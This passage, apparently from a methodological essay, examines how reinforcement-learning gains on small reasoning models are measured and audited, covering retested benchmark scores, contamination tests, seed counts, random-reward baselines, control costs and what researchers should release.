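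An appendix also includes the starting model for several 1.5B models, which makes it possible to compare gains as well as scores:

| Model | Published AIME 2024 score | Retest | Gain over R1-Distill-1.5B in the retest | Average gain on six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3 | 46.7% | 30.9% | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3% | 31.5% | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1% | 38.5% | +7.4 | +6.2 |
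| ProRL, first version | 48.1% | 45.6% | +14.5 | +10.7 |

Under equal conditions, the gains of Open-RS3 and STILL-3 on AIME almost vanish, while those of DeepScaleR and ProRL remain large. Longer answers cannot explain DeepScaleR's gain, because its typical response had about 6,300 tokens, compared with 11,400 for the starting model.

The same appendix suggests that the invented paper's baseline error is realistic. Tu and colleagues measured 66.7% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH questions, whereas the one-example paper reported a starting score of 36.0% for the same model on MATH-500.

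The contamination audit used the partial-prompt test from *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Given the first 80% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached the right answer 58.0% of the time and a Llama model 2.8%. Both scored zero on AIME 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama completed more questions exactly than Qwen2.5-Math-7B did, so Qwen is not simply better at completing any text.

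The comparison with Llama is weaker than it looks. The paper calls the model "Llama-3-1.8B", apparently a misprint for Llama-3.1-8B. Without a template, that base model rarely answers even complete questions correctly, so it would score badly on partial ones whether or not the questions were in its training data.

The results also varied with model size. When the Qwen3 base models were given 60% of each MATH-500 question, accuracy rose from 14.4% at 0.6B to 44.8% at 14B. Larger models may remember more, but they may also be better at inferring what is missing. Either way, researchers should test the model they train and not rely on results for a larger one.

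Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard with three parts:

- Both models get the same sampling budget. The paper plots accuracy against the number of attempts and reports at least three seeds with their spread.
- The paper reports how many questions each model leaves unanswered, their accuracy on questions that both attempt, and how well their confidence matches their accuracy. If a language model grades the answers, the researchers repeat the grading with several prompts.
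- The paper screens its benchmarks for contamination and includes at least one clean test.

The count of unanswered questions matters most for factual tests, where a model can gain points by guessing more. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered, while a 14B model trained with reinforcement learning left 103. On questions both attempted, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was 12.5% accurate and the reinforcement-learning model was 10.0% accurate. But a third 14B model, fine-tuned on reasoning without reinforcement learning, left 102 unanswered, so reinforcement learning isn't necessarily the cause of the lower count.

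This standard covers testing but not control training runs. The invented paper could meet all of it, report a fair 10-point gain, and still credit the new reward with 9 points that correct-answer rewards also provide. "Three seeds" is also ambiguous, because three tests of one trained model might satisfy it.

A reporting protocol from Gupta and Joshi fills much of this gap. They ask for random-reward and format-reward baselines, more than one model family, and scores for both the final and the best checkpoint. They also ask for the answer checker's error rates on the model's outputs at the start and end of training, since the checker may become less accurate as those outputs change. A researcher could combine the two lists and add the number of training runs needed to support the claimed gain.

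### What papers report and conferences require

Repeated training is still uncommon in research on reasoning. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) surveys methods for deciding which parts of a response or which actions deserve credit for a reward. Of the 42 papers it audits in full, one of the 15 on reasoning and nine of the 27 on agents report repeated training. The sample is not random, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

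Nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen models. Neither survey counts how many papers ran a random-reward arm.

Some papers explain why they omit error bars. In its conference checklist, *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) answers "No" to the question about statistical significance, citing the cost and common practice in RLVR research. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the same answer because running several seeds per configuration exceeded the budget.

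NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, allows such answers. An unofficial copy of its instructions, *paper information checklist*, gives the heavy computation needed as an example of a proper justification for omitting error bars. Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the checklist for asking authors to explain the assumptions behind their error bars without requiring them to release code. NeurIPS asks only for some reasonable way to reproduce the work.

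The invented paper supports part of this criticism. Its prompt and code would reveal that the baseline is 24 points too low, which a 2-point error bar around the 70% would not. But the code alone would not show that the 1-point advantage over correct-answer rewards may be luck.

Researchers who audit published results now have more places to publish their work. In 2026, NeurIPS included negative results among its contribution types, and its *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announced a trial track for reproducibility studies at that year's conference.

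### Controls in order of cost

The number of model responses roughly measures the compute needed. A 300-step training run like the one by Shao and colleagues generates about 307,000 responses, and the updates require additional compute. The table assumes a test of 500 questions, except for pass@256, which uses 200.

| Control | Responses to generate | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Rescore saved outputs with one parser | None | Answers lost to format |
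| Partial-prompt test of the starting model | 500 | Memorized questions |
| Test both models on new questions, four attempts each | 4,000 | Gains confined to old questions |
| Test both models under five prompts, four attempts each | 20,000 | An unfair baseline |
| Pass@256 for both models | 102,400 | Gains that more attempts would match |
| One random-reward run | 307,000 | A gain that needs no informative reward |
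| Five runs of each of three rewards | 4.6 million | Differences that are only luck |
| The same 15 runs on another model family | Another 4.6 million | A result specific to one family |

These figures are only a guide, because response length and model size also affect how much compute is needed. Tu and colleagues used about 3,500 GPU-hours to test 39 models, an average of 90 per model. One of Shao and colleagues' 7B training runs took 192 GPU-hours. Even with a 0.5B model, most training and evaluation runs in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* took 16 to 24 hours.

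Researchers who have no budget for more training can still carry out every control listed above the random-reward run. They can then claim a gain over a well-prompted starting model, but not that their reward caused it.

The first extra run is often best used to repeat an existing one with a new seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) recommends doing this before testing variations. Its three fine-tuning runs of a 35B model with identical settings differed by as much as 7.7 points, more than the effect of any change tested. The experiment did not use reinforcement learning on a small model, but the advice applies there too.

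Six runs are enough to test the main claim in the invented audit. Three runs with the new reward and three with random rewards would give an interval of ±3.4 points, so a 6-point difference would be distinguishable from zero. Splitting the six runs between the new reward and correct-answer rewards would give a difference of 1 ± 3.4 points, which is too uncertain to show which reward is better. The authors should drop the claim that their reward is better and use the runs to test whether it is informative.

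That calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed. A rank-based test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.10 with three runs per arm, however large the difference. With six per arm, the minimum is 0.002. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) went from three seeds to six for a similar reason. It compared a correct answer key with one written by a language model, and every run with the correct key outperformed every run with the model-written key.

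Adding seeds after seeing the results can produce false positives if researchers stop as soon as a difference becomes significant. The two groups of runs in that study were far apart, at 90.4% or more and 76.4% or less, so this is unlikely to matter there. For closer results, researchers should fix the number of runs in advance.

### What to release

| Material | What others can check with it |
|---|---|
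| Starting and trained checkpoints for every arm | Scores under other prompts, on new questions and with many attempts |
| Exact prompts, templates, sampling settings and token limits | Whether the baseline was fair |
| Every test response, with its question and grade | Format errors, truncation and question-by-question differences |
| The answer parser and its version | Whether it rejected correct answers |
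| Training logs, including reward, response length, entropy and clipping | When the gain appeared and whether training was stable |
| Scores for all seeds and checkpoints, including failed runs | Whether the authors picked a lucky result |
| Training data, settings and the exact version of the code | Whether the recipe works again |

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) comes close to a full release. It includes the training code, run settings, all saved answers, every grade, and the scripts that calculate the results. It also identifies which analyses were designed after the data had been seen. Readers can be more cautious about those analyses, because the data could have influenced their design.

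Individual outputs can expose faults that a total score hides. Liang and colleagues had to discard Llama results of 14 to 16 points because the evaluation program had silently scored unsupported mathematics tasks as zero. The corrected score for ordinary GRPO was 21.1. Anyone who saw only the average might have concluded that the model was weak, but correct answers graded zero would have suggested a fault in the evaluation program.

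Scores from every checkpoint are useful for a similar reason. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) states that its checkpoints were chosen using the same scores it reports, which inflates all the results and may favour some arms. A reward for exact answers came last, but only one seed showed a gap (6.9 points) clearly larger than this selection effect. With all the scores, a reader could compare the arms at a fixed step instead.

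### Auditing an incomplete release

Missing files do not show that a result is wrong, but they limit which claims an auditor can check.

| Available | What an auditor can do | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Total scores only | Compare the baseline with other published scores, and the gain with the usual spread between runs | Whether a better test would also raise the trained model's score |
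| Outputs but no checkpoints | Rescore the answers, count truncated responses and compare the models question by question | Results under other prompts or on new questions |
| Checkpoints but no outputs | Run new tests of both models | What went wrong in the original test, and how much training runs vary |
| Code and data but no checkpoints | Train the model again and add control arms | Whether a different result comes from luck or from an unreported setting |

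*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies errors in the reward, provides run records, analysis scripts and scores for individual seeds, so a reader can check the averages and the choice of checkpoints. But the reader can't be sure of rerunning the same program, because the archives do not identify the exact version of the code behind each run.

The records also show which seeds each arm used, which averages alone would not. The arm without reward errors used seeds 1, 3, 11 and 12, while the arm with 5% errors used seeds 1, 2 and 3. Only seeds 1 and 3 appear in both, so a comparison by shared seed would have just two pairs. The paper also reports that its untrained Qwen3 model scored below the model's official result. That matters for the total gain from training, but much less for comparisons between arms that started from the same model.

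Auditors who retrain a model should list every difference from the original set-up. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* lists them for its own replication, which used a training batch of 32 instead of 256. Without such a list, readers may mistake the effect of a changed setting for a failed replication.

An auditor can conclude more about the invented paper if its authors release more than the total scores. With only those scores and other groups' results of about 60% for the starting model, the auditor can say only that the fair gain is 10 points plus whatever a better test would add to the trained model's score. If the authors also release the trained checkpoint and it still scores 70% under the fair prompt, the gain for that checkpoint is 10 points. With the training code and 15 runs, the auditor can show that the new reward adds about 6 points more than random rewards do, but still can't tell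 whether it is better than rewarding correct answers.
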